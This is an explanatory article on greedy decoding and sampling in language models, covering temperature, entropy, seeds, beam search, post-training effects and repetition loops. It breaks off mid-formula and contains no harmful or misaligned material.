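# Greedy decoding in language models: why deterministic inference still yields fluent, capable output

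## How a language model turns probabilities into text

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word-part that might come next. Greedy decoding produces text by adding the most probable candidate, running the model on the longer text, and repeating, without using random numbers. The usual alternative, sampling, draws the next piece at random in proportion to its probability, so a candidate with probability 0.3 is chosen about 30% of the time. Many services let users switch between the two with a temperature setting, where 0 means greedy decoding.

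Writers disagree about how useful greedy decoding is. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that practitioners do not use it with large language models because the text comes out generic and often repetitive. Columbia University's *Generation* lecture notes recommend it as a sensible default for trying out a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list the same weaknesses in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, but still count greedy decoding among the widely used algorithms, citing Google's report on its Gemini models as an example. These writers probably disagree partly because they have different models and tasks in mind. The rest of the disagreement is easier to sort out after seeing where the random draw enters the process and what it can change.

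### One step, repeated

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most English tokens are roughly words, but German tokens tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. The model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each token it generates comes from this list.

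A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed after training. The model processes the input text through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that summarises the text so far. The weights also include a vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's raw score, or logit, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Some models also add a constant for each token.

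*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with vectors of length two. The text so far is "refund order please", and its summary vector is (1.0, 0.5). The candidate "lookup_order" has the vector (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. "deny_request" has the vector (−1.0, 0.0) and a logit of −1.0. The candidates' vectors are the same for every customer message, but the summary vector changes with the text, so a token can score high after one sentence and low after another.

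The softmax function then turns the logits into the next-token distribution, the probabilities of all possible next tokens given the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the rule picks a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding takes "all". The model then computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77, and greedy decoding takes "the".

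Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so one different token early on can change every probability after it. The model also ranks the possible next tokens afresh at each position, based on all the text so far. Greedy decoding therefore does not simply choose the most common words in the language. After "So long and thanks for all", for example, the top token is a good fit for that phrase.

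This also explains how such a crude rule can answer questions. Answers are high-probability continuations of questions, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a marker that an answer follows, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". Further training on requests and suitable responses strengthens this pattern. Whatever the model has learned about Darwin is already reflected in the distribution before any rule picks a token.

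### Softmax and temperature

Write zᵢ for the logit of token i. With temperature T, softmax gives the token the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution, the one that training fitted to text.

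Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 4, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.60, 20.09 and 2.72, which add up to 77.40, so the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. At T = 0.5 the logits double to 8, 6 and 2. The exponentials are now 2,981.0, 403.4 and 7.4, and the probabilities come to 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. Other temperatures work the same way:

| Temperature | Token with logit 4 | Token with logit 3 | Token with logit 1 | Token entropy (nats) |
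| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.380 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.090 |

To see where the first column is heading, divide the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of the leading token's scaled logit. The leader's share becomes

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T) + exp(−(z₁ − z₃)/T) + …)

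The gaps in this example are 1 and 3. As T shrinks, each gap divided by T grows without limit, each exponential goes to zero, and p₁ goes to 1. At T = 0.1, p₁ is already 0.99995. The formula depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, and so does taking exponentials. Greedy decoding would therefore pick the same token at T = 0.25 as at T = 2. Temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one.

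The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so programs that accept the value take the top token instead. This almost always matches the formula's limit as T approaches zero, but Hydari and Iqbal point out an exception. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, their probabilities are equal at every temperature and approach one half each as T goes to zero. Sampling at a vanishingly small temperature would choose between them at random. A greedy program breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically by taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, and so stays deterministic. Near-ties matter more in practice. If the two leading logits differ by 0.01, sampling at T = 0.01 still takes the runner-up 27% of the time, so a very low temperature is not always a safe substitute for greedy decoding.

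The last column of the table is token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely, which for three tokens gives ln 3, or about 1.10. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options. In the example at T = 1, this is exp(0.714) ≈ 2.04, so the uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Entropy rises steadily with temperature. At positions where it is close to 0, greedy decoding and sampling nearly always pick the same token, so the two methods differ mainly at the other positions.

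### Rules for picking the token

Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest probability. Sampling uses a random number to pick a token, and the simplest method is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. In the example at T = 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.705, the second 0.705 to 0.965 and the third the remainder. The program draws a number evenly between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.5 gives the first token and 0.8 the second. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the number to a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and points out that the dart carries no information about language, because the model has already set the length of every stretch.

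Most software that runs language models uses an equivalent procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, which is faster on graphics processors. As *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the program draws a random number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution for every token i, computes zᵢ + T·gᵢ, and takes the token with the largest result. This procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes it in a form that makes the reason easier to see. Suppose every token has an alarm clock that goes off at a random moment, and the clock's rate equals the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.26 has a clock with rate 0.26. The chance that a given clock rings first is its share of the total rate, which is the token's probability.

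Written this way, sampling and greedy decoding both pick the token with the highest score. Sampling adds noise to the logits first, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. At T = 0 the noise term drops out, leaving greedy decoding.

Sampling from the full distribution can produce tokens that make no sense in context, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. Each of these tokens is unlikely, but their probabilities add up. Aboulalaâ supposes that together they hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of never drawing one in 500 tokens is then 0.97 to the power 500, or about two in ten million. Once one is drawn, every later token depends on it. Two common rules exclude these unlikely tokens before sampling.

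Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from those tokens. With k = 2, the probabilities in the example at T = 1 become 0.731 and 0.269. With k = 1, only the most probable token remains, so the rule is greedy decoding. A fixed k suits some distributions poorly because they differ so much in shape. After "The capital of France is", a k of 50 keeps dozens of poor candidates, while at the start of a story it may exclude good ones.

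Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest, so the number of tokens it keeps depends on the distribution. In the example at T = 1, p = 0.9 keeps two tokens, because the first has a probability of 0.705 and the first two add up to 0.965. With p = 0.7, it keeps only the first token, which makes it the same as greedy decoding at this position. A system that samples with a moderate p is therefore greedy at many positions. Systems usually apply temperature before top-p, so a low temperature also reduces the number of tokens that top-p keeps.

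### Why greedy output repeats, and why sampled output can

Given the same weights and text, the network does the same arithmetic and produces the same logits. Training uses randomness inside the network (dropout, for example, disables random parts of it), but this is normally switched off when the finished model is used. Choosing the token with the largest logit requires no randomness either. Two runs from the same prompt therefore choose the same first token, then compute the same logits for the next one, and so on until the text ends.

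Hydari and Iqbal publish a script that shows this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. With greedy decoding on an ordinary processor, both copies produce the same 40 tokens. The output can change if the arithmetic does. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the small chat model TinyLlama repeated its greedy output perfectly when the number format stayed the same, but only 41% of its outputs were identical between two 16-bit formats that round differently. Outputs can also vary on commercial servers, because a request's rounding errors can depend on which other requests the server is processing. A tiny error is enough to swap two leading tokens that are nearly tied, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that such near-ties are common in models that reason at length.

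Sampling can be just as repeatable. Computers normally take their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Another of Hydari and Iqbal's scripts samples from the 50 most probable tokens at temperature 0.8 and gives each copy of GPT-2 its own generator with the same seed. The copies again match on all 40 tokens, because at each step they have the same text, compute the same probabilities and use the same random draw. The generator moves on with each draw, so repeating a prompt without resetting it will usually give a different output. Users see this in a chat window and can easily mistake it for a change in the model.

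In Liu and Han's measurements, the random seed determined almost all of the sampled text. They took text that two small models had generated by sampling at temperature 1 in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They then rebuilt the random draws from the seed and checked which token those draws would select at each position. The rebuilt draws recovered 98% of the tokens. At positions where the sampler had not chosen the most probable token, which are the choices that look spontaneous, the right seed recovered at least 97% of the tokens and a wrong seed only 4%. Karvonen and colleagues use the same fact to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. When the company and the checker share a seed, more than 98% of tokens match, and too many mismatches suggest a fault or a substituted model.

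Repeatability and greediness are separate properties. Greedy decoding assigns one output to each prompt, while seeded sampling assigns one to each pair of prompt and seed, so a user can change the seed to get a second answer. A developer can therefore reproduce a bug without giving up sampling, at least on hardware the developer controls.

Reusing one seed across prompts can make the answers less varied. In vLLM, when a program submits many prompts together with one seed, every prompt gets the same random draws at the same positions. A token with a favourable draw at the third position therefore has an advantage at the third position of every answer. According to Liu and Han, a token with probability p and draw x is chosen with probability exp(−x(1 − p)/p), where draws average 1 and lower draws are more favourable. A token with p = 0.1 and x = 0.1 is chosen 41% of the time instead of 10%.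 In five of the models they tested, between 6% and 9% of the samples under a shared seed opened with the same three words as another sample, against at most 0.3% when every prompt had its own seed. Each answer was still a fair sample on its own, but there was less variety across answers, which is what people usually sample for.

### The most probable token and the most probable text

Greedy decoding takes little compute, but it only approximates a search for the text with the highest probability under the model. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so starting with the most probable token does not always lead to the most probable text.

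Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most probable continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It misses the more probable text that starts with B (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) because it commits to A before considering what could follow B. Sampling at T = 1 would produce that text 36% of the time. Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020) gives a similar example in which greedy decoding continues "The" with "nice woman" (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20) and misses "dog has" (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36).

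Beam search is the standard partial remedy. It keeps several unfinished texts at once, extends each by every possible token, and retains only the most probable few. With two beams, the example keeps both A and B after the first step, compares 0.24 with 0.36 after the second, and ends with the more probable text. Beam search can still produce a less probable text than greedy decoding, although Hugging Face states that it always finds a more probable one. Suppose A has probability 0.51 and B 0.49, A's best continuation has 0.3, and B splits evenly between two continuations. The two texts that start with B then have probability 0.245 each and displace the one that starts with A, at 0.153. If A's text would continue with certainty and each of B's has ten equally likely next tokens, beam search finishes at about 0.025 and greedy decoding at 0.153. Such cases are probably uncommon, but they show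 that beam search also looks only a limited way ahead.

Finding the most probable text by exact search is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty tokens. *LLM Inference* (2025), a set of course slides from ÚFAL at Charles University in Prague, notes that the most probable sequence may also be a poor answer, and can even be empty. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, which favors short texts.

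Aboulalaâ uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to show how unusual the most probable sequence can be. The single most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, and an ordinary run has around ten tails. If human writing is like those ordinary runs, mostly predictable with an occasional surprise, then text with no surprises is unlike human writing, even though each token is the most probable one at its position. This is a real objection to greedy decoding for stories. It is much weaker when a request has one right answer, such as the capital of France, because the user doesn't want a surprising answer.

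The random draw adds no knowledge of language, and sampled output can be as repeatable as greedy output. Greedy decoding produces text that is neither the most probable nor typical, but is often good. This leaves the question of what the random draw contributes.

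## A million tokens from Qwen3-8B: how often the next token is in doubt

A random draw can change the text only where more than one token has a real chance of coming next. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University measured how common such positions are. They gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B the problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Sampling at T = 1, the model wrote long chains of thought totalling more than a million tokens, and the researchers calculated the token entropy at each position.

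Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the positions and above 0.672 nats at 20%. If there were only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.01 would mean probabilities of about 99.87% and 0.13%, and 0.672 would mean about 60% and 40%.

With more than two candidates, the same percentages are minimums. At any entropy below 0.69, one token must have more than half the probability. For a given leading probability, entropy is lowest when one other token has all the rest, and splitting the rest among several tokens raises it. So the leading token has at least 99.87% wherever entropy is below 0.01, and at least 60% wherever it is below 0.672.

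High entropy is harder to interpret. If the leading token has a probability of 85% and six others have 2.5% each, entropy is 0.69. That position would be in the most uncertain fifth of positions, although sampling would pick the same token as greedy decoding 85% of the time.

These minimums give a rough estimate of how often greedy decoding and sampling agree. Sampling picks the top token at least 99.87% of the time at half of the positions and at least 60% of the time at another 29%. That gives agreement at 68% of all positions without counting any in the uncertain fifth, so the true share is probably a good deal higher. The estimate compares single choices after the same text. Two complete answers still diverge quickly, because an uncertain position comes up every five tokens on average.

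### Which tokens are nearly certain

Wang and colleagues identified the 100 tokens with the highest average entropy and the 100 with the lowest, counting only tokens that appeared more than 100 times. The high-entropy tokens include words that link steps of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "unless" and "because", and words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "suppose" and "assume". The low-entropy tokens are mostly word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions. The researchers call the high-entropy positions forks, because the choice of token there can change the direction of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) add in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* that entropy is typically low when a model finishes a common phrase, does a simple calculation or follows a standard template.

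Low-entropy steps account for much of the fluency of greedy text. Spelling a long word, closing a bracket and copying a number from the line above are mostly steps of this kind, and readers notice mistakes in them at once. Grammar, spelling and routine steps therefore depend very little on chance.

The two methods diverge at forks, but the text usually stays fluent because the most likely tokens all fit the sentence. For example, "thus" and "however" can both begin a grammatical sentence. A choice between "so" and "thus" can have the same entropy as a choice between two methods of proof, so the choice of token probably changes the reasoning at well under 20% of positions.

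Greedy decoding has a small advantage at low-entropy positions. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has about 5,000 positions with entropy below 0.01, and at a worst-case rate of 0.13%, sampling would pick a token other than the most probable one at six or seven of them. Most of these slips are probably harmless. *ReSET* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) shows a harmful one in a reasoning model whose numbers had been compressed to four bits each. The correct word, "three", was still the most probable, so greedy decoding would have chosen it, but compression had given "four" enough probability for sampling to pick it occasionally, and the rest of the solution went wrong.

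### Other models and other text

The million tokens came from one model doing one kind of writing, and sampling produced all of them. Later measurements partly address each of these limits.

Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1.5 million tokens from R1-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The most uncertain fifth of tokens began at about 0.6 nats, close to the earlier threshold of 0.672. Entropy was again low for digits and operators and high at points where the reasoning could branch. Because both models come from the Qwen family, this agreement is weaker evidence that the pattern holds for other models. The researchers also found that uncertain tokens tend to occur near each other. In one chain of thought, step 45 had an average entropy of 0.3 and step 70 an average of 0.9, and even digits were less certain inside an uncertain step.

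*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured next-token entropy in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the model's own chat answers the median was 0.02 nats, which means that at half of the positions the top token had at least 99.7% of the probability. On English web pages the median was 1.74 nats, about the uncertainty of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. Other people's writing is much harder for the model to predict than its own, so the high share of near-certain positions in text that models write does not hold for text in general.

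The remaining limit is that greedy text may differ from sampled text. G. and Lindsey had the base model behind the same Llama system continue web pages at several temperatures. At T = 1, entropy stayed roughly flat as the text grew. At lower temperatures it fell, because predictable tokens made the next ones more predictable. Greedy output from Qwen3-8B would probably have an even larger share of near-certain positions than the sampled output did, but the same process can end with a base model repeating itself.

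### Changing the temperature only at forks

Wang and colleagues then tested whether forks matter for getting the right answer. They used one temperature at forks, where entropy was above 0.672, and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature at a time, keeping the other at 1, and scored each combination on the AIME problems.

Lowering the temperature at forks reduced accuracy significantly more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at forks improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere gave much worse results and could make the output nonsensical.

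The temperature formula explains most of this. When the top token already has a probability of 99.87%, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, but raising it makes other tokens much more likely. If there were only one other token, T = 2 would lower the top token's probability from 99.87% to about 96.5%, so sampling at 1,000 such positions would produce about 35 stray tokens instead of one or two. A real vocabulary has thousands of other unlikely tokens, and their probabilities rise as well.

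Lowering the temperature at the forks moves the model towards greedy decoding at exactly the positions where greedy decoding differs from sampling. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence against greedy decoding for this kind of work, where always choosing the most likely token can also make a reasoning model repeat itself in a loop. However, the test used only the 60 problems from two years of AIME, and a task with few important forks could give a different result.

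Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, with different results. Lowering the temperature at low-entropy tokens consistently helped, while changing it at forks helped little beyond a moderate increase. The difference is probably due to compression, which had introduced errors at near-certain positions that a lower temperature could remove. Their method lowers the temperature when a token's entropy is low for its step and raises it otherwise, which improved accuracy by up to about two points over the ordinary compressed model. A mixed rule like this, close to greedy where one token dominates and random at forks, fits both experiments better than pure greedy decoding or pure sampling.

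Training gives more evidence that forks matter. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a model attempt problems, checks the answers automatically and adjusts the weights to favour the tokens in correct attempts. Wang and colleagues made these adjustments using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The base model Qwen3-32B then scored 63.5% on AIME 2024 and 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 55.8% and 45.6% when they used all tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model gained very little. Using only the other 80% of tokens made results much worse, presumably because the model already got routine tokens right and had little to learn from them. Greedy decoding should benefit from this training too, because training can change which token ranks first at a fork.

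### What a token's probability includes

Choosing one token at a time looks short-sighted, since the program never compares whole answers. But the probability of a token already takes its continuations into account. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_N for the tokens of the answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, give the formula for a whole answer's probability, known as the chain rule:

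P(y₁, …, y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

Now keep y₁ fixed and add up this product over every possible choice of the later tokens. The last factor adds up to 1 whatever came before it, because it is a next-token distribution. Once it is gone, the factor before it adds up to 1 in the same way, and so on back to the second. What remains is

P(y₁ | x) = Σ P(y₁, y₂, …, y_N | x)

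where the sum runs over all values of y₂ to y_N. The probability of the first token is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. The same holds at every later position, given the text so far.

Greedy decoding therefore picks the token for which the texts beginning with it have the largest total probability. In the earlier example, A's probability of 0.6 was the sum of 0.24 for the most likely text beginning with A and 0.36 for all the other texts beginning with A.

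The total probability of a group of answers can be a better guide than the probability of the single most likely answer. Suppose a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model gives 70% probability to answers that begin with "Yes", spread equally over 100 wordings, and 30% to a single answer that begins with "No". Each "Yes" answer then has a probability of 0.7%, so an exact search for the most probable text would return the "No" answer. Greedy decoding would start with "Yes" because it compares the totals, 70% and 30%, when it picks the first token.

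The chain rule is a limited argument for greedy decoding. It holds for any next-token probabilities, including those of an untrained network, so it can't show that the network takes later text into account. Training makes the total useful by moving a token's probability towards how often that token comes next in similar text, much of which people wrote knowing what would come later. If many proofs of a certain type open with "Suppose not", a model can learn to favour "Suppose" without having worked out the proof.

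The total weights every continuation as sampling at T = 1 would, but greedy decoding follows only one. An opening can have the highest total because it leads to many mediocre texts.

### Rhymes settled before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, to see whether it computes anything about tokens it has not yet written. They asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Taking the most probable token at every step, the model completed the second line with "a starving rabbit".

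The researchers expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. To check, they used a more readable substitute for the network, in which units called features often represent recognisable concepts, and traced the features that contributed to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of that line, which sets up a comparison that can end in "rabbit".

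They then tested this on the real model by changing its internal activity. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line with a different structure that suited "habit", and adding features for "green" made "green" a likely ending. The intervention affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. So each token in the line was the most probable at its position, but the probabilities already depended on a word that came later.

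The evidence from this model has gaps. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between opening lines with different rhymes, then added that difference to its activity at the end of a new opening line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. They did the same with questions whose answer is a noun, where the word before it can be "a" or "an" depending on the noun.

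In another test, they took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text showed that a rhyme was needed. The earlier words were already leading towards it. This kind of planning therefore seems common, even in very small models.

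Knowing a rhyme six words ahead is much easier than knowing which method will solve a competition problem. When two tokens that begin different approaches have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one may still lead to the wrong approach. Greedy decoding will choose it on every run, and the model can recover only by writing something like "wait" and changing course later. Sampling would choose the other token some of the time.

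A model's confidence as it generates text is a weak guide to whether it took the right branch. *ERR+* (2026) reports that in several reasoning models, average entropy fell sharply during correct solutions to mathematics problems and stayed high during wrong ones. But Li and colleagues analysed 512 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B and found that average entropy did not separate good answers from bad ones. The total entropy of the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens did separate them, and was higher in the better answers. A correct solution may require several hard choices, so text with little uncertainty is not necessarily better.

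### How post-training narrows the choice

The share of near-certain positions depends heavily on post-training, which turns a base model into one that follows requests. Yang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions using the branching factor, the effective number of options calculated from the average entropy per token. They sampled 50 answers per prompt at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

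Much of the effect may come from the first few words. Yang and colleagues let a small instruction-tuned model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. The researchers suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions are already narrow.

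The stage of training that narrows the distribution most varies between models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. On a story-writing task, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% against 14.9% for fine-tuning. The narrowing also appears in greedy output. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that DPO lowered the average entropy per token of greedy answers to 200 questions by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776.

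Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to preserve more of the base model's uncertainty. After Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model this way, about 87% of its most uncertain positions were the same as before, and entropy tended to rise most where it was already high. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests something similar, though it measures the variety among whole answers. Fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in a version trained to reason and 38% in a version trained to answer directly, while a version trained only by reinforcement learning kept a median of 94%. There were exceptions, such as one set of school mathematics problems on which the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from the direct-answer version.

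Narrowing also depends on what the model is writing. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy on its own answers than on four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and lower still when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. The base model's entropy was not lower on the Llama answers, and formatting had only a modest effect on it. In a separate test, the researchers made vague requests, such as explaining why some food is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. The instruction-tuned model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model in all eight subjects tested.

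Where fewer tokens compete, the decoding rule should matter less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. They compared a cautious sampling setting (T = 0.6, top-p 0.9) with sampling from the full distribution at T = 1:

| Model | Cautious sampling | Full sampling | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
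| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

The instruction-tuned version lost less at both sizes. The researchers say such models usually lose less than 10%, which is true of the large model but not the small one. Post-training made the small model less sensitive to random draws, but much of that sensitivity remained.

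A model can also be nearly certain of the next token when the outcome should be random. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin. Both gave "heads" a probability of more than 99%, and all ten flips from each model came up heads. Asking for a fair coin made almost no difference. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave 4 a probability of 96%. In cases like these, even sampling gives almost no variety.

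## GPT-2 continuing web pages: why the most probable text was poor text

Much of greedy decoding's poor reputation goes back to one experiment on GPT-2. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human writing with web page continuations generated by GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, under nine decoding rules. The model was given up to 40 tokens from the opening of a page that was not in its training data, and it generated text until it produced an end-of-document token or reached 200 tokens. Each rule produced 5,000 passages.

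### Perplexity, loops and human ratings

Perplexity describes how predictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the N tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

If every token in a text had a probability of 1/10, the text's perplexity would be 10. Holtzman and colleagues looked for the decoding rule whose text had about the same perplexity under GPT-2 as human writing, rather than the lowest perplexity.

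They also counted how many passages ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of two or more tokens that appeared at least three times in a row. People then rated how typical the text seemed, with 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per decoding rule. A classifier used only these ratings and the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to the text to separate human from model writing. The resulting score, HUSE, is higher when the classifier separates the two less accurately.

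| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in loops. Beam search looped less often, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduced looping largely by producing shorter passages. Sampling at T = 1 almost never looped, but its text drifted off topic. A continuation of a news story about stranded whales brought in a Holden car and a nonexistent migrating animal called the "umidauda". Top-p sampling came closest to human text on perplexity and scored highest on HUSE.

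The researchers gave no HUSE score for greedy decoding or beam search, so the evidence against those two rules is the perplexity, the loops and the published examples. That is probably enough, since a page that repeats one sentence is clearly poor text even without human ratings.

### Token by token

The geometric average probability of a token, which is one divided by the perplexity, is about 8% for the human text, 67% for the greedy text and 4% for text sampled at T = 1. Over 200 tokens, these averages make the greedy passage about 10¹⁸³ times as probable under GPT-2 as the human one. A perfect search would have found something even more probable, and quite possibly worse, so GPT-2's poor writing did not come from greedy decoding missing a better and more probable text.

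Token probabilities also varied differently in the two kinds of text. In a looping beam search passage about computer vision, they settled into a high, regular pattern. In the human continuation of the same prompt, they jumped up and down, because an unlikely and more informative word would follow a predictable word or two. Human writing rarely stayed highly predictable for several tokens in a row.

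Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a property of language itself. People avoid stating the obvious, so they would not usually write a text made only of expected words. They therefore predicted that larger models trained the same way were unlikely to solve the problem.

### How a loop keeps itself going

Bland text need not be repetitive. Loops arise because a model gives a phrase a higher probability once the phrase is already in the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this on a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave to every token in every copy.

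After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. This happened even for the random strings, so the sentence does not have to make sense. When the text so far is "I love oranges. I love", the model can predict "oranges" by copying, without using any information about fruit.

When a sentence was repeated, its probability rose faster and reached a higher ceiling if it had started high. Greedy decoding produces such high-probability sentences, so it makes loops more likely to begin, and it has no randomness that could end one. In Xu and colleagues' greedy continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 1.4% when the same model used top-p sampling at 0.9 and 1.1% in human text.

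Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, give a simple formula for how long a loop lasts. While the text stays in the loop, every token is known in advance, so the probability of each next loop token is a fixed number that one run of the model can compute. Write q₁, q₂, …, q_M for the probabilities, under a given decoding rule, of the next M loop tokens. The probability that the loop survives all of them is

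P(survival) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_M

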